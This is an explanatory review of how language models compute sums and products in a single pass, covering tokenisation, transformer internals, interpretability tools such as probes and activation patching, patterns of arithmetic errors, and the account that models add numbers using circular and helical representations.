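# Arithmetic inside language models: how sums, products and chained calculations are computed and confused

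## How a language model answers 7 × 14 in one pass

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. This design includes no routine for multiplying numbers. Models nonetheless learn in training to answer many small sums and products correctly, though they also make mistakes. A model asked for 7 × 14 could conceivably answer 21, the sum of the two numbers, instead of 98. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have tried to work out how models do these calculations. The three main accounts are that models rotate numbers around circles, that they combine many small rules, and that they compute digit by digit.

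### One pass or many

A language model can get 98 for 7 × 14 in more than one way. Some systems send the calculation to a calculator program and copy back the result. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator built into the network of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Other systems write out intermediate steps, such as 70 + 28, before giving the answer.

Written working helps because each run of the network produces only one token, which may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that a run can use only the model's trained weights and the text so far. Once the number 70 is in the text, later runs can read it there, so the network need not hold it internally.

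*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 generated an average of 8,749 tokens per multiplication problem at its maximal reasoning setting and 21 at its minimal one. Switching reasoning off does not guarantee a direct answer. In the same comparison, Kimi K2, with no reasoning mode, averaged 13 tokens on additions and 78 on multiplications, which leaves room for some written steps.

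A single pass is one run of the network that produces one token, without written working or a calculator. The network must therefore compute 98, and any intermediate results it uses, between its first layer and its last. Everything that follows is about a single pass unless it mentions working or a calculator.

### From text to tokens

Before the network runs, a tokeniser splits the prompt "7 × 14 =" into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Older vocabularies were less consistent. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that a vocabulary built purely from the frequency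 of character strings may contain 710 but not 711, and they show such gaps in GPT-3's vocabulary.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 10 takes three tokens in Mistral and Phi models, which put a leading-space token before the digits, compared with two in Gemma and one in Llama 3. Outsiders have to infer how closed models split numbers into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) fed increasingly long numbers to a token-counting service for two Claude models, and the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. That pattern fits groups of three digits, although the count does not show where the boundaries fall.

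Tokenisation matters most at the output. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues explain in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that a model with whole-number tokens has to solve the entire problem in one pass, whereas a model with single-digit tokens has to work out only the next digit. Llama 3 receives 7, ×, 14 and =, and must produce 98 at once. Google's Gemma 2 receives 7, ×, 1, 4 and =, and produces 9. It then runs again with the 9 appended and produces 8.

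Leaving the 8 for a second run saves less work here than it seems to. The 9 is 7 × 1 plus the 2 carried over from 7 × 4 = 28, so the first run already has to take the units column into account. If that run yields 2 instead of 9, the second run has to continue from "7 × 14 = 2", and 21 is a natural way to finish.

The way a tokeniser splits digits can affect arithmetic on long numbers, though 14 and 98 are too short for this to matter. Some tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and the groups don't line up with place value. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were markedly better at long additions when commas forced the digits to be grouped from the right.

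### Layers, heads and neurons

The network itself is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, known as the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling operation called normalisation, as

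h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLPₗ(h′)

where h is the residual stream, Attn the layer's attention heads and MLP its feed-forward block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). Since every step is an addition, the vector at the last layer equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at the equals sign, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each available position, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result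 to the stream at the equals sign. A head that gives most of its weight to the token 14 therefore copies information about 14 to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

A position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so in "7 × 14 =" the vector at 7 is the same whichever operator follows. The position of 14 is the first where the network can combine both operands and the operator. The network must assemble its result at the answer position, which is the last token before the answer, here the equals sign.

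An MLP block processes each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the block's input at that position, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines the pattern in the residual stream that makes it fire, and a column of W₂, which is the fixed vector it adds, scaled by how strongly it fires. A neuron might fire when the residual stream indicates a product between 90 and 99, and add a vector that makes the tokens for those numbers more likely.

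After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the power of the difference between their logits, so if the logit for 98 (the product) is 2 higher than the logit for 21 (the sum), 98 is about 7.4 times as likely. If the final normalisation is treated as a fixed rescaling, this difference is a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons. In a model with a single token for each of these numbers, one can therefore calculate whether any component pushes the answer towards the product or the sum.

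### Two prompts that differ in one token

The prompts "7 × 14 =" and "7 + 14 =" differ only in the operator. Addition and multiplication are commutative, so swapping 7 and 14 changes neither answer, but it does change what the network can compute at the earlier positions. The pair is only a worked example, and no published experiment appears to have used this exact pair.

Multiplying 7 by 14 gives 98, and adding them gives 21. Both results are multiples of 7, because 14 is twice 7. But 98 is even and 21 is odd, their last digits differ, and 98 is more than four times as large. A network could therefore get some properties of the product right while still favouring addition.

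### Tools for looking inside

Researchers use probes and the logit lens to observe a network's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes. They use activation patching and ablation to change those activations and see how the output changes. Most of this work uses models with public weights, since both kinds of experiment require access to the activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. The probes in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used the embeddings of single-token numbers below 1,000 to predict their remainders after division by various numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the probes for GPT-2 scored 99.4 on odd versus even and 99.9 on the last digit, but −9.4 on the remainder after division by 7. Such probes could tell 98 from 21 by parity or last digit but would miss that both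 are multiples of 7.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may pick up a merely correlated property or, if it is powerful enough, fit noise. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may exist in a form that the probe cannot extract.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's output to show which tokens the model would rank highest if the computation stopped there. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied it to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Number tokens gained probability from about layer 9. The correct sum emerged as early as layer 26 when all the numbers were below 100, but only around layers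 35 to 40 for the larger problems.

The same experiment exposes a weakness of the method. The first operand was the top-ranked token after at least one attention layer in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%. In 64% of cases, one appeared without the other. The model performed well on these sums, which it could hardly have done without both operands, so the missing one was presumably present in a form that the lens does not display.

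Early layers are especially hard to read because their vectors may not be in the format that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the lens's top predictions in these layers, most likely because there are so many of them. A later method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that this removes much of the plain lens's bias towards certain tokens, which persists until the very end of the network. But because the correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can hide intermediate steps.

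A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an intermediate vector changes the final layer, on average, at the same and later positions. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found it useful for multi-step problems, but mainly in the middle layers. All of these lenses work token by token, so a quantity without its own token is hard to see.

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causes a model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on "7 × 14 =" and saves its activations, then runs "7 + 14 =" and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from 21 towards 98, the copied activation was enough, in that context, to bring about multiplication. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows the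 behaviour into one that lacks it reveals what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way reveals what is necessary to maintain it. If two heads each carry the × sign to the answer position and either would be enough, overwriting one with its "+" version changes nothing, even though both take part.

Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Comparing 7 × 14 with 7 + 14 can reveal components that respond to the operator, but not those that treat 7 and 14 the same way in both runs. Finding components that carry the operands would take a different comparison, such as 7 × 14 with 7 × 13.

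In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan patched activations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, between questions with different operands. At the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 had large effects on the answer. They then chose operands that differed but gave the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, while that of attention hardly changed. Attention seems to bring the operands to the last token, where the MLPs produce the result. The operator follows a similar route.

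Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether the answer is still correct. If it isn't, the component mattered, but its role remains unclear. It may have carried the number 14, or only the information that a number should come next. A component may also matter even when the answer stays correct, because others can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup components and cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

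### Naming the wrong answers

An operation error is an answer that would be correct if the operator were different. An operand error is an answer that would be correct if one of the operands were slightly different. In a carry error, a digit is wrong because the wrong amount was carried from the column to its right. When 7 × 14 is worked out on paper, 7 × 4 gives 28, so the 8 is written down and the 2 is carried. Adding that 2 to 7 × 1 gives 9, and the answer is 98. If the 2 is not carried, the answer is 78.

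| Error | On 7 × 14, correct answer 98 | On 7 + 14, correct answer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 21 (the sum) | 98 (the product) |
| Operand | 91 (7 × 13), 105 (7 × 15), 112 (8 × 14) | 20 (7 + 13), 22 (7 + 15) |
| Carry | 78 (carry dropped), 88 (1 carried instead of 2) | 11 (carry dropped) |

Some wrong answers have more than one possible explanation. For 7 + 14, an answer of 11 could come from dropping the carry or from reading 14 as 4. When the operands are small, using the wrong operation can be hard to distinguish from narrowly missing the right answer. For 2 × 3, an answer of 5 could be either error, because 5 is the sum of 2 and 3 and only one less than their product. With 7 × 14, the two errors are easy to distinguish because the sum, 21, is far from both the correct product, 98, and the neighbouring products.

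A name like "carry error" describes the wrong answer without identifying its cause. Llama 3 produces 98 as a single token, so an answer of 78 from that model would count as a carry error even if the network never carried the 2 from 28 into the tens column.

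## What wrong answers look like

Most of the evidence on language models' arithmetic mistakes comes from long additions, where wrong answers tend to follow a few patterns. Researchers have paid much less attention to small problems such as 7 × 14.

### Long sums

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave seven systems the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked 100 questions, with A and B both random numbers of that length. If a reply contained several numbers, they leniently marked the one closest to the true sum.

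Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most of the systems already made some errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually wrote a short program to do the addition. It still made occasional errors when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

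A 100-digit answer takes many passes through the network, and Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning the models did before answering. But most of the wrong answers fitted one of two patterns.

In a misalignment error, the model's answer looks like the sum with one number shifted one or more columns too far left. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one column to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten columns. They estimate that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

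In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. One example is answering 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19, where the units add up to 10. Models write their answers from left to right, so researchers classified each answer by its leftmost wrong digit. Close carry errors were far more common than carry errors at other column totals. The difficulty therefore seems to be in telling totals of 9 from totals of 10, rather than in carrying itself.

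| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | One (inferred) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to three (inferred) |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to three |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | One (inferred) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | One |

Models with similar totals can make different kinds of errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. The percentages describe only the answers, not their causes.

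Tokenisation seems to play a part in misalignment. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. At any other length, the last token holds only one or two digits. The most common shift was three columns for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one column for the Gemini and Gemma models, matching the number of digits in their tokens. But models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens cannot be the only cause.

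### Whether errors are independent

Bie and colleagues also tested whether close carry errors occur independently. If they do, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p should correctly answer a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 15 close carries, that comes to about 86%.

To check this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and counted how many of those carries the model handled correctly before its first error. Gemma 3 27B closely matched the prediction. Other models matched it less well, and several were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

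*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that accuracy did not closely follow the curve expected if every token of the answer had the same independent chance of being wrong. Under that assumption, accuracy would shrink by a constant factor with each extra token. The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on, on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list.

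They propose instead that small errors in attention build up over the length of the task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. They treat the largest error in an answer as a random vector whose typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The probability that it stays below the threshold, and hence the model's accuracy, is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

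where r measures the noise per token, q is the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls. The formula fitted most of the data well, although there were systematic deviations on some tasks and it failed completely on one.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues tested independence using only correct answers and answers with close carry errors. A single misalignment can make most of an answer's digits wrong at once, so excluding misaligned answers removes one obvious reason for errors to occur together.

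### Newer models

Models have become much better at long sums. In 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reported that Google's Minerva 540B, a model trained for mathematics, got over 80% of 10-digit additions right but only a little over 20% of 18-digit ones.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models with a small system he had built for exact arithmetic. The main comparison, run on 31 October 2026, used 20 problems at each of 11 lengths, with sums of 10- to 1,000-digit numbers and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. Of the 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon answered 207. The problems these three missed were all sums of numbers with more than 100 digits.

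Nine of Gemini's 13 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude were complete, and differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could be a carry error, while hundreds of wrong digits would be more typical of misaligned digits, but Mohsenvand does not sort the errors by type. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the one-problem gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude means little.

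These models ran at high reasoning settings, with up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and Mohsenvand describes no use of tools. Their scores therefore measure what they can do with a lot of working, and are little evidence of what they can do in a single pass. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, sometimes wrote at length even with reasoning off. In that setting it got 15 of 20 two-digit products right, and four of its five failures happened because it reached a 4,096-token limit. With reasoning on, it got only three right and ran out of tokens on the other 17.

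*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), also shows rapid progress. Its seven products range from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In May 2025 no model solved the hardest one. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right on all five attempts. The page does not list reasoning or tool settings, so these scores do not measure single-pass ability either.

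### How often models use the wrong operation

There appears to be no published count, for any model or prompt format, of how often models use the wrong operation on small sums and products. We therefore don't know how often a model answers 21 to 7 × 14, adding instead of multiplying, and error rates on long sums can't be used to estimate this.

The categories that Bie and colleagues used would not identify such errors. Their prompts contained only additions, so a model could never give a sum in place of a product. If it gave a product in place of a long sum, the answer would have about twice as many digits as the correct one, and they would have classed it as "runaway", their term for an answer at least 50% too long. On a short problem such as 7 + 14, they would have classed an answer of 98 as "other". Even an answer of 11, which comes from dropping the carry, would not count as a close carry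 error there, because the units column adds up to 11.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on every product of one- and two-digit numbers, but had no category for answers that give the sum instead of the product, such as 21 instead of 98 for 7 × 14. It reports that wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by an average of only 1.1%. Since 21 is about 79% too low, answers that far off can have made up at most about 1.4% of that model's errors. This limit applies to only one model and does not cover cases such as 2 × 3, where the sum and the product are close.

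Counting operation errors would also require carefully chosen problems. The problem 2 × 2 is useless because the sum and the product are both 4. Even 7 × 14 is not ideal, because the sum, 21, is a multiple of 7, so a researcher could reasonably class it as a slip within the seven times table. 7 × 13 works better because the sum, 20, is not a multiple of either number. A count would also need a baseline, since a model might wrongly answer 20 to products whose operands do not add up to 20.

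### Choosing an operation and carrying it out

In a word problem, the model has to work out which operation to use. Suppose a question asks how many pens there are in 7 boxes of 14. A model that writes "7 + 14 = 21" has added correctly but chosen the wrong operation, while one that writes "7 × 14 = 21" has chosen the right operation but miscalculated. If the model writes only "21", a reader can't tell which mistake it made. The error rate on word problems therefore doesn't measure how often models miscalculate when the problem gives them the × sign.

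For *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers collected calculations that models had got wrong while solving word problems, then gave the same models those calculations on their own. The models did much better. The researchers suggest that models rely on memorised arithmetic, which they learned mostly from standalone calculations and recall less reliably in the middle of ordinary text.

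Part of the improvement could come from the choice of calculations, because the second test used only ones that the model had already got wrong. If some of those errors came from randomness in how the model picks its words, a second attempt would produce more correct answers even in the same format. Retesting the models on a matching set of calculations they had got right would help separate this effect from the effect of the new format.

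People also misunderstand the language of a problem or miscalculate. *Word problems*, a review of research on human performance, attributes most errors to these two causes and notes that some wrong answers come from a correct calculation based on a misreading.

### Errors people make

Psychologists have studied human errors on small products in much more detail. In *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016) collected more than 90,000 answers from 513 users of a mental arithmetic app. Error rates rose as the numbers grew, and rose faster for multiplication than for addition. Their fitted equations give an error rate of about 13% for 7 × 8 and about 6% for 7 + 8.

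About 43% of the multiplication errors were correct answers to a neighbouring problem in the times table. People who got 6 × 8 wrong were more likely to answer 42 (6 × 7) or 54 (6 × 9) than 47 or 49. Since 47 and 49 are closer to 48, a simple tendency to land near the right number would not produce this pattern.

In *Language does arithmetic*, Kraut and Pixner (2022) describe the usual explanation that people store multiplication facts in a network of associations. A problem such as 7 × 4 activates its own answer, 28, but also partly activates neighbours such as 7 × 3, 7 × 5, 6 × 4 and 8 × 4. Retrieving a neighbour's answer instead produces an operand error, such as 24 for 3 × 6. People are also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it shares a tens digit with the correct one, so for 3 × 6, which is 18, they are more likely to accept 12 than 24.

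Something similar happens with larger products. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* (Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi, 2025) describes an experiment in which students practised such products and then judged proposed answers. They were worse at rejecting 52 than 60 as the answer to 4 × 14, which is 56. Both wrong answers are multiples of 4, but 52 also has the correct tens digit. For 7 × 14, which is 98, the corresponding error would be 91, which is 7 × 13 and also starts with 9.

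Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi asked 32 students to solve every product of a one-digit and a two-digit number with an answer below 100, including 7 × 14. For each problem, they counted the one-digit multiplication facts that shared a digit with it. Students were slower and less accurate on problems with more of these facts, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the answer. This fits the idea that related facts interfere with the calculation, but speed and accuracy don't show which wrong answers the students gave.

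There is also evidence that people confuse addition with multiplication. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi cite a finding that people take longer to reject 4 + 5 = 20 than 4 + 5 = 15, presumably because 20 is the product of 4 and 5. In another experiment, people saw two numbers, such as 7 and 6, and had to decide whether a third number was one of them. They were slower to reject 42, the product, than 45, so the product seems to come to mind even when the task requires no calculation. In both experiments, though, the product interferes, whereas answering 7 × 14 with 21 would require the sum to interfere with a multiplication. The experiments also measured how long people took to reject a number, not how often they gave it as an answer.

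*Math Error Types and Correlates in Adolescents*, a study of young people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, counts answers such as 3 for 5 + 2 as incorrect operation errors. It separately defines a switch error, in which the person carries on with the operation from the previous question. The same distinction would be useful for language models, because a prompt may contain several additions before 7 × 14, and the model might carry on adding.

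We also found no figure for how often people give the sum when asked for the product, though the psychological literature is large and may well contain one. Even if people and models made this error equally often, their reasons could differ. The human research suggests testing whether the sum and the product of the same two numbers compete inside a model. Response times can't show this, because a single pass goes through the same layers for 2 × 3 as for 7 × 14. A closer equivalent is the probability that a model gives to the sum, 21, when it correctly answers 7 × 14 with 98. A count of right and wrong answers does not include that probability.

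## The view that models add by rotating numbers on circles

Finding out whether the sum and the product compete inside a model requires knowing how the model computes each one. Researchers know more about sums. According to one detailed account, the model stores each number as a set of positions on circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. This idea came from studies of tiny networks trained on a single task, and later work extended it to language models such as GPT-J and Llama.

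### Numbers as angles

If it is 9 o'clock and 5 hours pass, the hour hand turns through five twelfths of a circle and stops at 2. The same method works for a circle with any number of steps. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at 360n/T degrees, and its position has two coordinates,

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T),

where 2π stands for a full turn. Such a pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature. It repeats every T numbers, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the period-10 circle, and that position gives the last digit.

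One circle stores only a remainder, but several together can identify a number. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on a period-2 circle, 2 on a period-5 circle, 7 on a period-10 circle and 17 on a period-100 circle. The period-100 circle could distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 21 into 20 or 22. The period-2 circle helps tell them apart because 21 is directly opposite both 20 and 22 on it.

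| Period | 7 | 14 | Sum of the two angles | 21 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | 72° | 216° |
| 10 | 252° | 144° | 36° | 36° | 288° |
| 100 | 25.2° | 50.4° | 75.6° | 75.6° | 352.8° |

On every circle, the angles of 7 and 14 add up to the angle of 21. On the period-10 circle, where each step is 36°, 7 is at 252° and 14 is at 144°. Their sum is 396°, which is one full turn plus 36°. The number at 36° is 1, the last digit of 21.

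The product of 7 and 14 ends in 8, which sits at 288° on the circle. Multiplying 14's angle by 7 gives 1,008°, which is two full turns plus 288°, but adding the angles of 7 and 14 does not give 288°. The two positions still contain enough information to find the product's last digit, because it depends only on the last digits of the operands, and 7 × 4 ends in 8. The network would have to combine the positions in some way other than adding their angles.

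Rotation could multiply numbers if they were arranged in a different order around the circle. For example, if the remainders after division by 5 are placed with 1 at 0°, 2 at 90°, 4 at 180° and 3 at 270°, each quarter turn doubles the remainder, modulo 5. To multiply 7 by 14, a model could then add the angles for their remainders, 90° for 2 and 180° for 4. The total, 270°, is the angle for 3, which is the remainder of 98. But the circles that researchers have described in language models put the numbers in counting order.

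A network works with coordinates, so it would have to add two angles α and β indirectly, for example with the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Each term multiplies a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some researchers therefore call the method the "Fourier multiplication algorithm", even though it adds numbers.

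The network must then turn the resulting positions into an answer. One simple way is to score each candidate n by how closely it lines up with the computed sum s on all the circles, adding up cos(2π(s − n)/T) over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. If s is 21, 21 scores 4, while 20 and 22 score only about 1.1. But 11 and 31 score about 3.8, because they differ from 21 only on the period-100 circle, and 121 also scores 4. A model that stored numbers this way should therefore be prone to errors of exactly 10 or 100, and experiments on two models have found both.

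### From one-layer networks to GPT-2

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces the idea to single-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that such networks could solve problems they had not seen in training once they had learned to represent numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues described the angle-adding method in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock algorithm.

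Zhong and colleagues also found another method, the Pizza algorithm, in some of these networks. A network using it first produces waves that depend on half the combined angle, and its MLP then converts them into waves that depend on the full angle. So even a one-layer network can add on circles in more than one way.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for circles in a language model. They further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in ways such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. When they applied the logit lens between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

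They next examined what each attention layer and MLP contributed to the logits. Some raised the logits of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers with the right remainder; the MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. When plotted against the candidate answers, these contributions formed waves, and the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For this problem, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to single out 108.

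Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by removing either the long ones, with periods above about 10, or the short ones.

| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in its MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in its attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. So the long waves seem to give the rough size of the answer and the short ones its exact position.

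Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition starting from random weights. It reached only 94.4% accuracy and showed no strong short waves, but it reached perfect accuracy when they gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on ordinary text. The circles therefore seem to come from general language training, and the model can then use them for arithmetic.

### The helix and the Clock algorithm

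Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the residual stream after its first layer. For numbers below 100, they also found a direction along which the vectors moved roughly in a straight line as the number grew. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

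helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The nine entries of B(a) describe one line and four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period-2 wave is less certain, because it stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361.

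They then used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relied on the helix. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix for the original number, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the model's own vector and with three other approximations. One used the nine directions along which the vectors varied most, found by principal component analysis.

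| Replacement for a's vector | Rise in the logit for a + b | Rise in the logit for a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix did better than the principal components, although it could use only a fixed set of shapes. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula cannot fit any arbitrary pattern. Removing the helix from the residual stream hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the number's whole vector.

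From these and further experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark pieced together how GPT-J computes a + b:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the answer position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

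For 7 + 14, the vector at the equals sign should therefore resemble the helix for 21. The best evidence comes from patching the answer position. In some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the original activations better than 27 principal components did. Individual neurons also fit the account. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and their inputs rose and fell with a, b and a + b at the same four periods. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with values from a fitted formula, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

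Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers did most of the calculation of remainders, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs seem to build the sum. The results may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the logits. In GPT-J, some late heads pass the a + b helix from earlier MLPs to the logits, so by that measure they would appear to do a calculation that the MLPs had already completed.

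Circles may also make addition more reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fit very well (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Dropped carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, such as 11 for 7 + 14, because these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors come from reading the answer off the helix. They found that GPT-J's final logits peaked at intervals of 10, which boosts answers 10 above and below the correct one, and also favoured smaller numbers.

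### Months, weekdays and hours

A model with a general method for adding on circles might also use it for problems that do not look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. It does this even though earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months on a circle, so it could have moved six places round from August.

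Llama correctly answered 82% of the month questions with intervals of up to a year, 92% of similar questions about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method trained to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. Swapping only the values along those directions between two prompts should change only that piece. For example, if the month from "six months after October" replaces the one in "two months after April", the answer should become December.

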